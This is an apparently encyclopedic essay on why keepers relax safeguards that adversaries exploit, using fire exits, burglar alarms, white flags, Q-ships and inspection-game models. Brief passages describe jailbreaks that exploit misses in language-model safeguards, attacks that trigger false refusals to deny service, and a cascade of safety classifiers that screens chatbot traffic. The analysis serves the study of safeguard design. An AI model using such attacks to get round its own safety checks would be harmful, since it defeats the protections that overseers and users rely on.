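# How safeguards get switched off when adversaries exploit them

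## What it means to exploit a safeguard

A safeguard is a rule, device or habit that limits what its keeper does, or warns the keeper, to prevent harm. The keeper is the person or body that operates the safeguard and can relax it. Examples of safeguards include burglar alarms, the laws of war that forbid soldiers to fire on an ambulance, the radio link through which a human controls an armed drone, and an AI chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb. Outsiders can predict how these safeguards will act, and an opponent can sometimes use that predictability against the keeper. Soldiers have raised a white flag to lure an enemy into the open, and burglars have set off alarms until the guards stopped coming. Some keepers respond by strengthening the safeguard, but others switch it off, which often endangers people who had no part in the abuse, such as wounded soldiers or shoppers in a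 burning building.

A shop's fire exit illustrates every part of the problem. In the United States, *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, a rule from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires that employees be able to open the door from the inside at all times, without keys, tools or special knowledge. The shop may fit a panic bar that leaves the door locked only from the outside, but it may not fit any device or alarm that could hinder escape if the device failed. An exit may be locked from the inside only in mental, penal and correctional facilities, and only if supervisors are continuously on duty and there is a plan for getting the occupants out. The shop therefore cannot lock its back door against anyone who is already inside.

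Such a door can fail in two ways. If it jams during a fire, that is a miss, or false negative, because the safeguard fails to act when the danger is real. If it opens for a shoplifter when nothing is burning, that is a false alarm, or false positive, because the safeguard acts when there is no danger. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A door that opens less readily lets out fewer thieves but holds back more people in a fire. Ross Anderson's chapter *Locks and Alarms*, from his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), treats this trade-off as a problem throughout the field.

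### Evasion and exploitation

To exploit a safeguard is to use its normal operation to one's advantage. A thief does this if he walks into a shop during opening hours, fills a bag and leaves by the fire exit, because the door opens as the law requires. If he instead picks the lock on the front door at night, he has evaded a safeguard, since the lock failed to keep him out. Anderson teaches alarm design through imaginary thefts, including one in which a burglar hides in a gallery's broom cupboard until one in the morning, snatches a painting and heads for the fire exit. The alarm goes off, but he is on his motorbike in less than a minute, and the police arrive twelve minutes after the alarm.

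*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) drew a similar distinction in computer science, sorting attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors by the error the attacker wants. A virus author wants the detector to miss the virus, while an unscrupulous merchant may want a false alarm that blocks customers from reaching a competitor's web store. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) applied the distinction to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, depend on a safeguard's misses. The paper's own attacks depend on false alarms, which block harmless requests and deny ordinary users the service.

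Exploiting a safeguard usually involves a false alarm, but not always. An army that holds its fire because civilians are standing next to an enemy gun has correctly identified the civilians, but the enemy still benefits from its restraint.

Evasion tends to lead to hardening, which means changing a safeguard to make it harder to evade or exploit. In lock bumping, for example, an intruder inserts a specially cut key and taps it with a mallet, which makes the pins of many common locks jump into the open position. After two Dutch hobbyists publicised the trick in 2005, manufacturers brought out more complex locks, and amateur locksmiths reported attacks on many of those too. Each time, the remedy was a better lock, because the owner had suffered from a safeguard that did too little.

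When someone exploits a safeguard, its keeper suffers because the safeguard worked. Making a fire door open faster and more reliably also makes it more useful to shoplifters, and the cheapest way to stop the losses is to padlock it. The door's costs and benefits also fall on different people. The shop may lose stock through it every week, while staff and customers need it perhaps once in the life of the building, if ever.

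Both tendencies have exceptions. Hardening has drawbacks that can lead people to remove a safeguard. Anderson put a high-security lock on his front door at ten times the price of a standard one. His family took about a week to learn to use it, and he removed it after a few years because it had begun to stick open. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that users who notice a learning system's failures may lose confidence and abandon it. This can happen after misses as well as false alarms. Keepers also sometimes harden a safeguard that adversaries have exploited. Many police forces now give priority to burglar alarms confirmed by a video link, which makes faked alarms less useful to thieves while real ones remain just as useful to owners.

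### Forms of exploitation and the keeper's responses

Adversaries exploit safeguards in five main ways. They may imitate a protected sign, for instance by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. They may shelter where the safeguard's keeper has promised not to act, as gunmen do when they fire from among civilians, or as a shoplifter does on a smaller scale by leaving through a fire exit that must stay unlocked. They may trigger false alarms until the keeper stops believing the alarms. They may read or jam a signal that the safeguard needs, as when a submarine finds a merchant ship by the lights the ship shows to avoid collisions. Or they may count on predictable caution, like a pedestrian who steps in front of a self-driving car because it is sure to brake.

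Bank robbers have long counted on banks' caution about their customers' safety. A robber can always threaten to shoot a customer, Anderson notes, and by the 1980s banks had stopped trying to make robbery as hard as possible and adopted a policy of "give him all the cash he can see". They kept this caution even though robbers exploited it, and accepted the loss. After three of its employees were shot dead in a bungled robbery, the coffee chain Starbucks went further and looked for a way to reduce the loss. It moved its safes from the manager's office to the front of the store, where they were visible to passers-by and, by camera, to a control room. Losses fell in the stores that tried it.

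A keeper who does not tolerate the abuse can harden, narrow, suspend or remove the safeguard. Hardening the fire exit might mean adding a loud alarm to the panic bar and a camera above the door, which would still open at a push. Narrowing makes a safeguard act in fewer cases while still covering the dangers it exists for. Suspension turns it off for a limited time, place or case, such as by bolting the door during the Christmas rush. Removal turns it off indefinitely. Narrowing, suspension and removal are all forms of relaxation, though they leave very different amounts of protection.

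Police response to burglar alarms is a clear case of narrowing. Many forces have a policy that after too many false alarms from one site, typically three to five a year, they won't send a car there until the alarm company or another keyholder has gone to look. Police still respond to a real burglary at the site, but more slowly.

Narrowing a safeguard can endanger the people it no longer covers. KTNV's *Statement issued on emergency doors after reports of door not opening*, an undated report from a Las Vegas television station, describes a shooting in a Ross clothing store. A customer ran for the rear emergency exit with her seven-year-old niece and found about five people pushing at a door that would not open. A sign on one of the store's exits told users to push until an alarm sounded and said that the door could be opened in 15 seconds. A law enforcement source told the station that shops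 commonly use such delays against shoplifters who flee through emergency exits. County officials said that the door had worked properly, because building codes are written for fires, and a fire alarm or the sprinklers would have released it. The delay held up shoppers who were running from a gunman, though they came out unharmed. Ross would not discuss the doors, so the evidence that the delay was aimed at thieves is the source's account of common practice.

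### Drift and sabotage

Safeguards also decay without an adversary. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how this happens in industry. Workers have some freedom in how they do a job, within limits beyond which the firm fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Management pushes away from economic failure and workers lean towards less effort, and both pressures move the work towards the limit of safety. Extra layers of defence do not stop this movement, because a breach in one layer has no visible effect while the others hold, so under cost pressure all of them tend to degenerate. Rasmussen read the court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry disaster as evidence of this gradual drift towards unsafe work, rather than of independent failures that happened to coincide.

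The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related process at NASA, which she called the normalization of deviance, in which departures from a safety norm gradually become ordinary practice. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* retells her account. Engineers knew that the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters were a problem, and they used heat-resistant putty as a patch. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to regard the flaw as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. Challenger lifted off at 36°F and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members.

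Nobody intended either kind of decay, and nobody profited from the accidents. An adversary, by contrast, notices what works and repeats it. But exploitation and drift both lead to less protection at lower cost, so drift is always another possible explanation when a keeper blames an adversary. For example, a shop that wants to manage with fewer staff has a reason to lock its back door whether or not anyone steals through it.

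Sabotage does involve an adversary, but one who breaks the safeguard instead of using it. A thief who cuts the wire from a window switch by day and comes back at night has disabled the alarm without any decision by its keeper. In the 2015 burglary of a safe deposit company in Hatton Garden, London, the ringleader sabotaged the alarm by blocking its signal with a mobile phone jammer. Jamming becomes exploitation when the safeguard's own response to the lost signal gives the adversary what they want. For example, a drone that must ask a human before firing may fall idle once its link is jammed.

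Some attacks begin as sabotage and end as exploitation. In the attack that Anderson considers the most powerful against burglar alarms, the thief cuts the telephone line, hides in the bushes, and counts the uniformed men who arrive and leave. If the numbers match, somebody has probably decided to repair the line in the morning, and the thief has several hours to work. His success depends on the keeper's decision to leave the site unguarded.

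### Three questions about cause

A case belongs to the pattern only if an adversary exploited the safeguard and the keeper relaxed it as a result.

A fire exit may be padlocked because of neglect rather than because thieves exploited it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Padlocked, blocked emergency exit doors endangered workers* (2022) describes a Dollar General store in Baldwin, Wisconsin, where inspectors found emergency doors shut with a bike lock and a board, and boxes of merchandise in the way. Managers said the doors needed repairs to close properly. OSHA concluded that the company had left the problem unrepaired since September 2021, in a year when fire officials inspected the store 11 times and ordered it to close six times. The company had certainly relaxed the safeguard, but its failure to repair the doors explains this well enough without theft.

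The theft from the National Gallery in Athens in January 2012 is harder to judge. Smithsonian magazine's *How a Self-Professed ‘Art Freak’ Pulled Off a Bold Heist* (2021) follows the confession of a construction worker who said he had acted alone. On a Sunday evening he set off alarms from outside the building until the only guard on duty disabled at least one of them. Around four in the morning he entered through an unlocked balcony door, crawled into a gallery and waved his arms to test the sensors. No alarm sounded, and less than seven minutes later he had a Picasso, a Mondrian and a sixteenth-century drawing.

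That looks like exploitation followed by suspension, and the police gave much the same account within days of the theft. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2012), in *Using False Alarms to Disable Security*, quoted their account and said he had already described the technique in a book. The German broadcaster DW reports instead that the thief set off an alarm at one door to draw the guard away, during a three-day staff strike. If that is all that happened, nobody relaxed a safeguard and the alarm was only a diversion. Later investigations also found too few guards, an outdated alarm system and reduced camera coverage, so the gallery alarm may have been silent for some reason other than the guard's decision. The early police account makes it more likely that all three answers are yes, though a museum with a second guard might have sent someone to look again before it turned anything off.

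Timing alone doesn't show that an abuse caused a keeper to relax a safeguard, because a keeper who already wanted to be rid of it can use the latest abuse as an excuse. Better evidence is what the keeper said before anyone demanded a justification, whether the keeper relaxed the safeguard further than the abuse could explain, and whether similar keepers who had suffered no abuse relaxed theirs too.

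### Why abandoned safeguards are easier to find

Even a case where the answer to all three questions is clearly yes shows only that exploitation can end a safeguard, not how often it does. Abandoned safeguards produce citations, lawsuits and newspaper stories, while a fire exit that still opens at a push after shoplifters have used it for twenty years produces hardly any. Anderson, discussing an imaginary burglar who comes through the roof on a rope, observes that the press loves ingenious thefts, and he advises designers to find out what actually goes wrong, not just what crime writers suppose.

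Recorded cases can greatly overstate how often exploited safeguards are removed. Suppose that adversaries exploit 1,000 safeguards and that keepers remove 50 of them. If writers record 40 of the removals but only 10 of the 950 survivals, removals make up 80 per cent of the recorded cases, when the true share is 5 per cent. Adding more cases from the same kind of source does not help, because most survivals are still missing. Some removals also go unrecorded, since a guard who switches off a troublesome sensor at night has little reason to write it down.

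## When switching a safeguard off looks worthwhile

Switching off an exploited safeguard may be sensible, because above a certain level of abuse the safeguard does its keeper more harm than good. Two small models show where that level lies, one for signs that adversaries imitate and one for alarms that go off too often. Both use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Imitated signs

Suppose that soldiers on a long campaign keep meeting people who raise a white flag. Some mean it and others want to lure the soldiers into the open, and the soldiers can't tell which until they have decided what to do. Let q be the share of flags that are false, B the value of honouring a true flag and L the loss from honouring a false one. Disregarding a flag counts as zero. Honouring flags then pays as long as

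(1 − q)B ≥ qL,

which gives a limit of q* = B/(B + L). If B is 1 and L is 4, the limit is 20 per cent. One deception costs as much as four honest surrenders are worth, so the soldiers need at least four true flags for every false one.

This sum includes the whole value of a true flag, but much of that value goes to the person who surrenders and lives. If the soldiers count only a quarter of it, B falls to 0.25 and the limit drops to about 6 per cent. If 10 flags in 100 are false, honouring all of them is worth 90 − 40 = 50 to everyone taken together, but 22.5 − 40 = −17.5 to the soldiers. When between 6 and 20 per cent of flags are false, the soldiers would drop a rule that still does more good than harm.

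Giving up a safeguard can save its owner much less than it costs other people. Lojack, for example, is a radio tag hidden in a car that lets the police find the car if someone steals it. Where many cars carry the tag, the police catch thieves quickly and the workshops that break up stolen cars close down. *Locks and Alarms* cites an estimate by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt that a motorist pays about $100 a year for the tag, while other people gain $1,500 from the drop in car crime.

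### False alarms

Now take a gallery with a burglar alarm. Let r be the number of real dangers per night, d the chance that the alarm averts one, H the harm if it does not, n the number of false alarms per night and c the cost of each. Keeping the alarm on pays as long as

rdH ≥ nc.

Suppose a thief comes once in a thousand nights (r = 0.001), the alarm stops him four times out of five (d = 0.8), a theft costs 10,000 and each false alarm costs 2. The alarm then prevents an average loss of 8 a night, so it is worth leaving on up to a limit of four false alarms a night. That is 4,000 false alarms for every real thief, which is tolerable only because a theft costs 5,000 times as much as a false alarm.

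Meteorologists use a similar rule to decide when to issue a warning, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. The paper prices the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and a wolf attack at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). Since the response costs a tenth as much as an attack, the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent, even though up to nine in ten of his cries may then be false. In a simpler version from the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a wasted alarm, so up to 99 false alarms are worth it.

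The alarm model leaves out the tendency of d to fall as n rises. The villagers in the fable, for example, gave up after two or three false alarms. According to *Locks and Alarms*, experience in electronic warfare suggests that radar operators perform worse once more than about 15 per cent of alarms are false, and most people who respond to burglar alarms face a much higher rate. If each nightly false alarm reduced d by 0.1, the gallery's limit would fall from four to fewer than three.

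Explaining false alarms can slow this decline. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing for University College London's Warning Research Centre, writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. But she distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and notes that people have taken less protective action over time against hazards with a high share of false alarms.

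### Options between on and off

At five false alarms a night, the gallery's alarm imposes a burden of 10 and averts 8 worth of harm. A keeper who compares only "on" with "off" will switch it off. But suppose a camera lets the guard check the room before getting up. This removes four of the five false alarms, but he misses a few more thieves on the dim screen, so d falls to 0.7.

| Setting | Harm averted per night | Cost of false alarms | Net value |
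|---|---|---|---|
| On | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On, with filter | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The keeper is right that "off" beats "on", but loses 5 a night by ignoring the filter. If the filter always removes four out of five false alarms, the alarm is worth leaving on until there are more than 17 false alarms a night. Even at one false alarm a night, the alarm is worth 6.6 with the filter and 6 without it, so the gallery had a reason to buy the camera well before the trouble started. These values leave out the price of the camera, which would have to be below 5 a night for the filter to beat "off" at five false alarms.

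Raising the threshold for warnings can have a similar effect. Roulston and Smith modelled people who comply less as false alarms increase. When protection costs a hundredth of the possible loss, the usual rule is to warn at a probability of 1 per cent. In the most favourable case, waiting until the probability reached about 30 per cent cut the expected cost by more than half, because people were more likely to act on the rarer warnings. For rare events and very intolerant audiences, the reduction was less than 5 per cent.

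Some filters reduce false alarms without missing more real dangers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a change to its classifiers, smaller models that check requests to Claude and Claude's answers for dangerous content. The first version raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7 per cent. In the new version, a check that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them, so it can raise many false alarms without troubling users. Over a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, and Anthropic estimates that it added about 1 per cent to the computing required.

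Anthropic also found the new system harder to defeat than the old one. Part of the improvement came from a classifier that reads a request and its answer together. This classifier cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50 per cent more computing. If the only options had been to run it on everything or switch it off, the extra computing might have seemed too much. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the system, reports that the final design needed one fortieth as much computing as using such a classifier on everything.

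### What the adversary wants

In both models the level of abuse is fixed, but in reality adversaries choose it, and their aims differ. An imitator needs the safeguard to stay on. For example, a warship disguised as a merchant vessel can lure a submarine only if submarines usually spare merchant vessels. Each exposed fake makes the next one less likely to work, so imitators lose by overusing the trick.

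Biologists see the same limit in animals. Some harmless species look like poisonous ones, which predators have learned to avoid. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a review of how different forms persist within a species, explains that such mimicry works less well as mimics become more common relative to the animals they copy. Predators may also stop relying on appearance. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that used 4,800 mealworms to test whether wild birds taste doubtful prey before deciding whether to eat it. Tasting lets a bird reject some of the poisonous prey that it would attack if it simply ignored warning colours.

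An imitator who controlled every false flag could keep the share of false flags just below 20 per cent, and the soldiers would go on honouring every flag. Many independent imitators will find this harder, because each keeps the whole gain from a successful fake but bears only part of the harm from lost trust. Together they may use so many false flags that the soldiers stop honouring any, even though every imitator wants the trick to keep working.

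Someone who provokes false alarms may want the safeguard off, as the Athens gallery thief apparently did. In the model, if a gallery already has one false alarm a night, four more are enough to make "off" look better than "on". Once the keeper switches the alarm off, the thief has no reason to provoke more false alarms, and the alarm would be worth 6 a night again if someone turned it back on.

The guard also miscalculates by ignoring that the false alarms are evidence of danger. With five false alarms a night, the alarm is worth keeping on if r is at least 0.00125, only a quarter above its usual level. A guard who suspects that someone is rattling the doors on purpose should put the risk of a burglary far higher than that. His calculation favours switching the alarm off only if he can infer almost nothing from five false alarms in one night about what will happen next.

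Other adversaries don't care about the safeguard at all, as when satellite-navigation interference aimed at drones sets off false terrain warnings in passing airliners.

### Faking as an inspection game

Game theorists study contests like the one over white flags as inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Here an imitator decides whether to raise a false flag, and the soldiers decide whether to honour the flags they see. Suppose the imitator gains 1 if he raises a false flag and the soldiers honour it, loses 3 if they don't, and gets 0 if he doesn't raise one. The soldiers' payoffs are the same as before.

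If the soldiers honour every flag, imitators gain by faking, and fakes become more common. Once more than 20 per cent of flags are false, the soldiers do better by ignoring them, so faking stops working and imitators give it up. With few fakes left, the soldiers do better by honouring flags again, so neither side can settle on one fixed choice.

The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side mixes its choices so that the other can't gain by changing. The soldiers will honour some flags and disregard others only if both choices are worth the same to them. That requires (1 − q)B = qL, so the share of fakes must be q*, or 20 per cent. The imitators are indifferent when the soldiers disregard a quarter of flags, because three gains of 1 then balance one loss of 3. This result assumes there are enough potential imitators to bring the share of fakes to 20 per cent. If they could fake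 at most one flag in ten, the soldiers would honour every flag and accept the losses.

The equilibrium share of fakes depends on the soldiers' payoffs, not the imitators'. If the loss from a failed fake rises from 3 to 9, the share stays at 20 per cent, but the soldiers now disregard only a tenth of flags. Harsher punishment for imitators therefore helps people who raise true flags without reducing the share of fakes. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect".

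People in experiments follow the theory only roughly. For *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play such a game on computers at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal money from one another, and the rest could pay to inspect them. In theory, raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 should have left theft at 50 per cent and cut inspections from 83 per cent to 20. Inspections fell by less than that, and theft fell as well.

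Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, modelled players who copy more successful ones. In very large populations, the share of offenders never settled but circled the equilibrium, sometimes widely, and its average over each cycle matched the equilibrium. In smaller populations, chance could eliminate one kind of behaviour, and a very high penalty usually made offending disappear. But players in the model never reinvent a behaviour that has died out, which is a poor assumption for a trick as well known as the false white flag. The 20 per cent limit is best taken as a level around which faking rises and falls.

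The soldiers gain nothing from honouring flags at the equilibrium, because the losses from fakes cancel out the benefit. They could do better by committing to a policy in advance. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) discuss this as leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and sticks to it. If the soldiers committed to ignoring slightly more than a quarter of flags at random, imitators would lose on average and stop faking. Every remaining flag would be true, and the policy would be worth nearly 0.75 per flag instead of zero.

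The drawback is that the soldiers would have to keep ignoring a quarter of the flags even when they knew that all of them were genuine. Committing to check flags, for instance by making people approach slowly with their hands in view, could deter fakers with far less harm to those who are surrendering, but only if the check caught enough of the fakes.

### Why removal lasts

In the inspection game, soldiers go back to honouring flags as soon as fakes become rare. Real keepers may leave a safeguard off long after the abuse has ended, partly because the benefits of removing it are immediate and the harms seldom are. The gallery that switches off its alarm at five false alarms a night saves 10 every night, and has about a 90 per cent chance of going the next hundred nights without a thief. If none comes, it will have saved 1,000 and lost nothing, and its managers may conclude that they never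 needed the alarm.

Switching a safeguard off also cuts off the information that could justify switching it back on. With the alarm off, nobody learns that the false alarms have stopped. Soldiers who ignore every white flag will see few fake surrenders, because faking no longer works, and they may never learn which of the people they fired on really meant to surrender.

Often it is nobody's job to restore a safeguard. A guard who silences an alarm solves his own problem that night, but whoever turns it back on will be held responsible for the next false alarm and get no credit for any theft it prevents. People have even less reason to restore a safeguard when the harm would fall on outsiders.

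False alarms can make switching off a safeguard look worthwhile even without an adversary, as testimony about the Deepwater Horizon suggests. The oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Three months later, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told investigators that the fire and gas alarm had been off for a year because of false alarms, according to PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says*. The system still sent readings to a computer monitor, but its sirens and lights were off.

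Williams said he had asked about the settings in 2009. According to WBUR's *Worker* (2010), he was told that the company did not want a false alarm to disturb people at three in the morning. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* recounts that he took the matter to his supervisors, who told him their orders were to keep the alarm as it was.

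Williams believed a working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. Transocean, which owned the rig, produced statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, so it is more certain that someone chose to silence the system than that the silence made the disaster worse. On Williams's account, the crew had quieter nights for a year, and the arrangement continued even after the technician responsible for the equipment questioned it.

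### Duties, law and doubt about the numbers

In both models the keeper knows the numbers, but q in particular is hard to know. Suppose that 10 per cent of flags are false, well below the 20 per cent limit, and that each unit of soldiers judges by the last ten flags it saw. About one unit in fourteen will have seen three or more fakes by chance, and will wrongly conclude that honouring flags is no longer worthwhile. Memory probably adds to the error, because soldiers remember an ambush more vividly than a surrender that goes smoothly.

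The models also leave out a keeper's reputation. Soldiers who fire on white flags may teach their enemies to fight to the death, which raises the true value of B. Anger can instead lead to negative reciprocity, in which one side answers a breach of a rule by breaking the rule too. An angry keeper may abandon the safeguard while fakes are still far below the limit.

The law can make removing a safeguard less worthwhile by penalizing it, or it can take the decision away from whoever maintains the safeguard. The American rule on fire exits, for example, makes shopkeepers bear the cost of theft even when locking the exits looks worthwhile.

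Some people would object to making this calculation at all. Someone who raises a white flag in good faith has deceived nobody. Yet under the model, the value of his life goes into an average, and soldiers may shoot him once other people's lies push that average past a limit. People who object would say that soldiers have a duty to spare him, whatever the share of false flags.

A practical argument supports the same position. If an adversary wants a safeguard gone and knows that its keeper will abandon it after five false alarms, he knows how many to cause. If the keeper will never abandon it, he has no such target. However, imitators do best against a keeper who honours every sign unconditionally, since they can fake signs as often as they like. The keeper then has to deal with them in other ways, such as checking signs or punishing fakers after capture.

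A duty of this kind rules out switching the protection off, but it doesn't settle how to provide it. Soldiers who must never fire on a white flag still have to decide how far away to stop the people carrying it and how many of their own to send forward. They can weigh the risks and drawbacks of those choices without treating the surrender itself as something to trade off.

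## Faked protection, from decoy ships to deceived machines

To keep false white flags rare, the law of war makes it a crime to kill under cover of one. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives examples such as pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian, and misusing the red cross emblem.

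### Perfidy and lawful ruses

Armies may still deceive one another. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. An inflatable tank makes the enemy waste shells, and if he learns to distrust what looks like a tank, nobody the law protects is endangered. But a fake ambulance works only because the enemy obeys the rule against attacking ambulances, and after one ambush he may fire on the next real one. In terms of the white-flag model, the ban on perfidy tries to keep the share of fakes below q*, the point at which honouring the sign stops being worthwhile.

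The ban on perfidy is narrower than the idea behind it. Corn points out in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) that perfidy is an offence only if it achieves a result, so a fighter who feigns surrender, opens fire and misses everyone has not committed it. Corn wants the law to cover attempts too. The United States, which never joined the Protocol, holds that feigning protection to capture someone may be lawful. Sean Watts argues in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014) that when states turned a broad notion of betrayal into a technical term, they lost much of its purpose, which was to keep the law of war a trusted means of communication between enemies. For example, a soldier who wants to surrender can get that message across only if the people trying to kill him believe it.

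### Prize rules and Q-ships

German submarines faced this problem in the First World War. Prize rules required a warship to stop and search a merchant vessel, and to ensure its crew's safety, before sinking it. According to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Prize Law*, by the historian John Abbatiello, a submarine had no room for a captured crew and could rarely spare sailors to take the ship into port. Its captain therefore surfaced, let the crew get into their lifeboats and sank the ship. While the submarine waited on the surface, even a lightly armed steamer could outgun it.

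The British navy used that wait to trap submarines. In November 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, ordered a small steamer with two hidden guns to catch a submarine that was sinking ships off Le Havre. Later ships of this kind were called Q-ships. *Q-Ships of the Great War* (Coder, 2000) describes how they worked. When a submarine appeared, the Q-ship pretended to flee while slowing down. Part of the crew, the "panic party", then scrambled into the lifeboats, sometimes leaving behind a man who screamed to be picked up. The gunners stayed hidden until the submarine came close. Then the crew dropped the false structures around the guns, raised the Royal Navy's ensign and opened fire.

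Submarine captains also surfaced to save torpedoes, since they carried only 8 to 12 and could sink a small ship with the deck gun. The Q-ships therefore relied on this habit as well as on the captains' obedience to the law, and the navy chose vessels of 200 to 4,000 tons because a captain might have thought a bigger ship worth a torpedo.

About 200 vessels served as Q-ships. They fought more than 70 engagements and sank fewer than 14 submarines, and about 27 Q-ships were lost. Fewer than one engagement in five sank a submarine, and the British lost roughly two Q-ships for each submarine sunk. These figures leave out the submarines that Q-ships damaged and the merchant ships that wary submarine captains left alone, neither of which Coder could count.

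Q-ships succeeded mainly in the summer of 1915 and the first half of 1917. The collier Prince Charles sank U-36 in July 1915, the first sinking by a Q-ship working alone. By 1917 many submarine captains had stopped surfacing near suspicious ships, and some circled a target under water, looking through the periscope for hinges in the hull. Q-ship captains responded by packing their holds with timber and letting torpedoes hit them, hoping to stay afloat until the submarine surfaced to finish sinking them. Submarines sank 16 Q-ships that year, most of them without warning, and no Q-ship sank a submarine after September.

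The false flag is easier to defend against a charge of perfidy than the panic party. Naval custom let a warship fly false colours until it attacked, and Article 39 of the Protocol, which the Case Matrix Network reproduces, leaves the rules on flags at sea unchanged. But the panic party also pretended to be civilians in distress. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare that a group of experts completed in 1994, classes it as perfidy to attack while feigning civilian status or distress, and gives a crew taking to life rafts as an example.

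### The Baralong incident

On 19 August 1915 the Q-ship Baralong found the submarine U-27 shelling the Nicosian, a British freighter carrying mules for the army. The Nicosian's crew were already in the lifeboats. Baralong's commander, Godfrey Herbert, flew the American flag and signalled that he was saving lives. He steered behind the freighter, which hid his ship from the submarine, then uncovered his guns and sank U-27 with 34 rounds.

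About a dozen Germans swam for the Nicosian. Herbert, who said he feared they would scuttle the ship, ordered his riflemen to fire. Six men got aboard, and Herbert sent marines who hunted them down and shot them. Witnesses reported that the submarine's captain died in the water with his hands raised, though accounts vary. Herbert's crew had seen the bodies from the liner Lusitania, which a submarine torpedoed that May, and Coder writes that they revelled in having avenged the Lusitania.

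American mule handlers from the freighter told their consul what they had seen, and the story reached the newspapers. The German government, which Coder notes had not commented on Q-ships until then, demanded a murder trial. The ruse and the killings were separate wrongs, but German propaganda could now present them as one. Submarine commanders had also learned that a steamer whose crew had taken to the lifeboats might be a decoy, and that the men still aboard might kill them even after they were beaten.

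### The turn to unrestricted submarine warfare

Germany dropped prize rules three times, in February 1915, March 1916 and February 1917. A common account blames the British for making the rules too dangerous to keep. The historian Mark Karau gives a version of this account in *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* (1914-1918-online, 2023). He writes that Q-ships and deck guns on merchant ships made the rules "extremely hazardous" for submariners, and that British ships confused matters further by flying neutral flags. According to Karau, Germany responded to these measures by allowing its captains to ignore the rules, and cited the British blockade as its justification.

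The dates are evidence against the Q-ships having contributed to the first decision. Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone on 4 February 1915, and no decoy sank a submarine until that June. Germany said at the time that British interference with its food supply had forced it to act. The British ambassador in Washington, Cecil Spring Rice, answered that a German submarine had torpedoed the Amiral Ganteaume, with 2,000 unarmed refugees aboard, in October 1914. One attack does not prove that Germany had a policy of attacking passenger ships, but it shows that at least one captain had fired on one before the abuses that were supposed to explain such attacks.

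The Baralong affair did not lead Germany to drop its remaining limits either. On the day Herbert's men shot the survivors, another submarine sank the liner Arabic and killed three Americans. The United States threatened to break off relations, and within weeks Germany had forbidden attacks on passenger liners and ended the first campaign. American newspapers first reported the Baralong affair only after that, in the autumn. Germany was outraged, but it did not begin another campaign around Britain until the following March.

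Armed merchant ships more plausibly caused the second campaign. A German memorandum of February 10, 1916, in the US State Department's archive, announced that Germany would treat them as belligerents, and Abbatiello says that the navy used the arming of merchant ships to win approval for the campaign. A visible gun weakens the case for giving warning, because a submarine captain who surfaces next to one may not survive. The campaign lasted less than two months. After a submarine torpedoed the passenger steamer Sussex, the United States again threatened war, and on April 24 the German government ordered a return to prize rules.

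The best test of whether those rules had become unworkable is the restricted campaign that German submarines waged from the autumn of 1916, while Q-ships were still at sea. The submarines sank about 400,000 tons of shipping a month, which suggests that decoys had not made surfacing suicidal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because captains often broke the rules. *German Naval Policy, 1916‑1917*, a chapter of the British official history, says that they frequently torpedoed ships without warning despite their government's promises.

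### The calculation of December 1916

Admiral Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the naval staff, made the case for the third campaign in a letter of 22 December 1916 to Field Marshal Hindenburg, who led the army. Holtzendorff estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping kept Britain supplied, about 3 million of it neutral. He expected unrestricted submarine warfare to sink 600,000 tons a month and frighten away two fifths of the neutral ships. Over five months, his figures work out as follows.

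| | Restricted campaign | Unrestricted campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 2.0 million tons | 3.0 million tons |
| Neutral ships frightened away | none counted | 1.2 million tons |
| Total loss to Britain | 2.0 million tons | 4.2 million tons |
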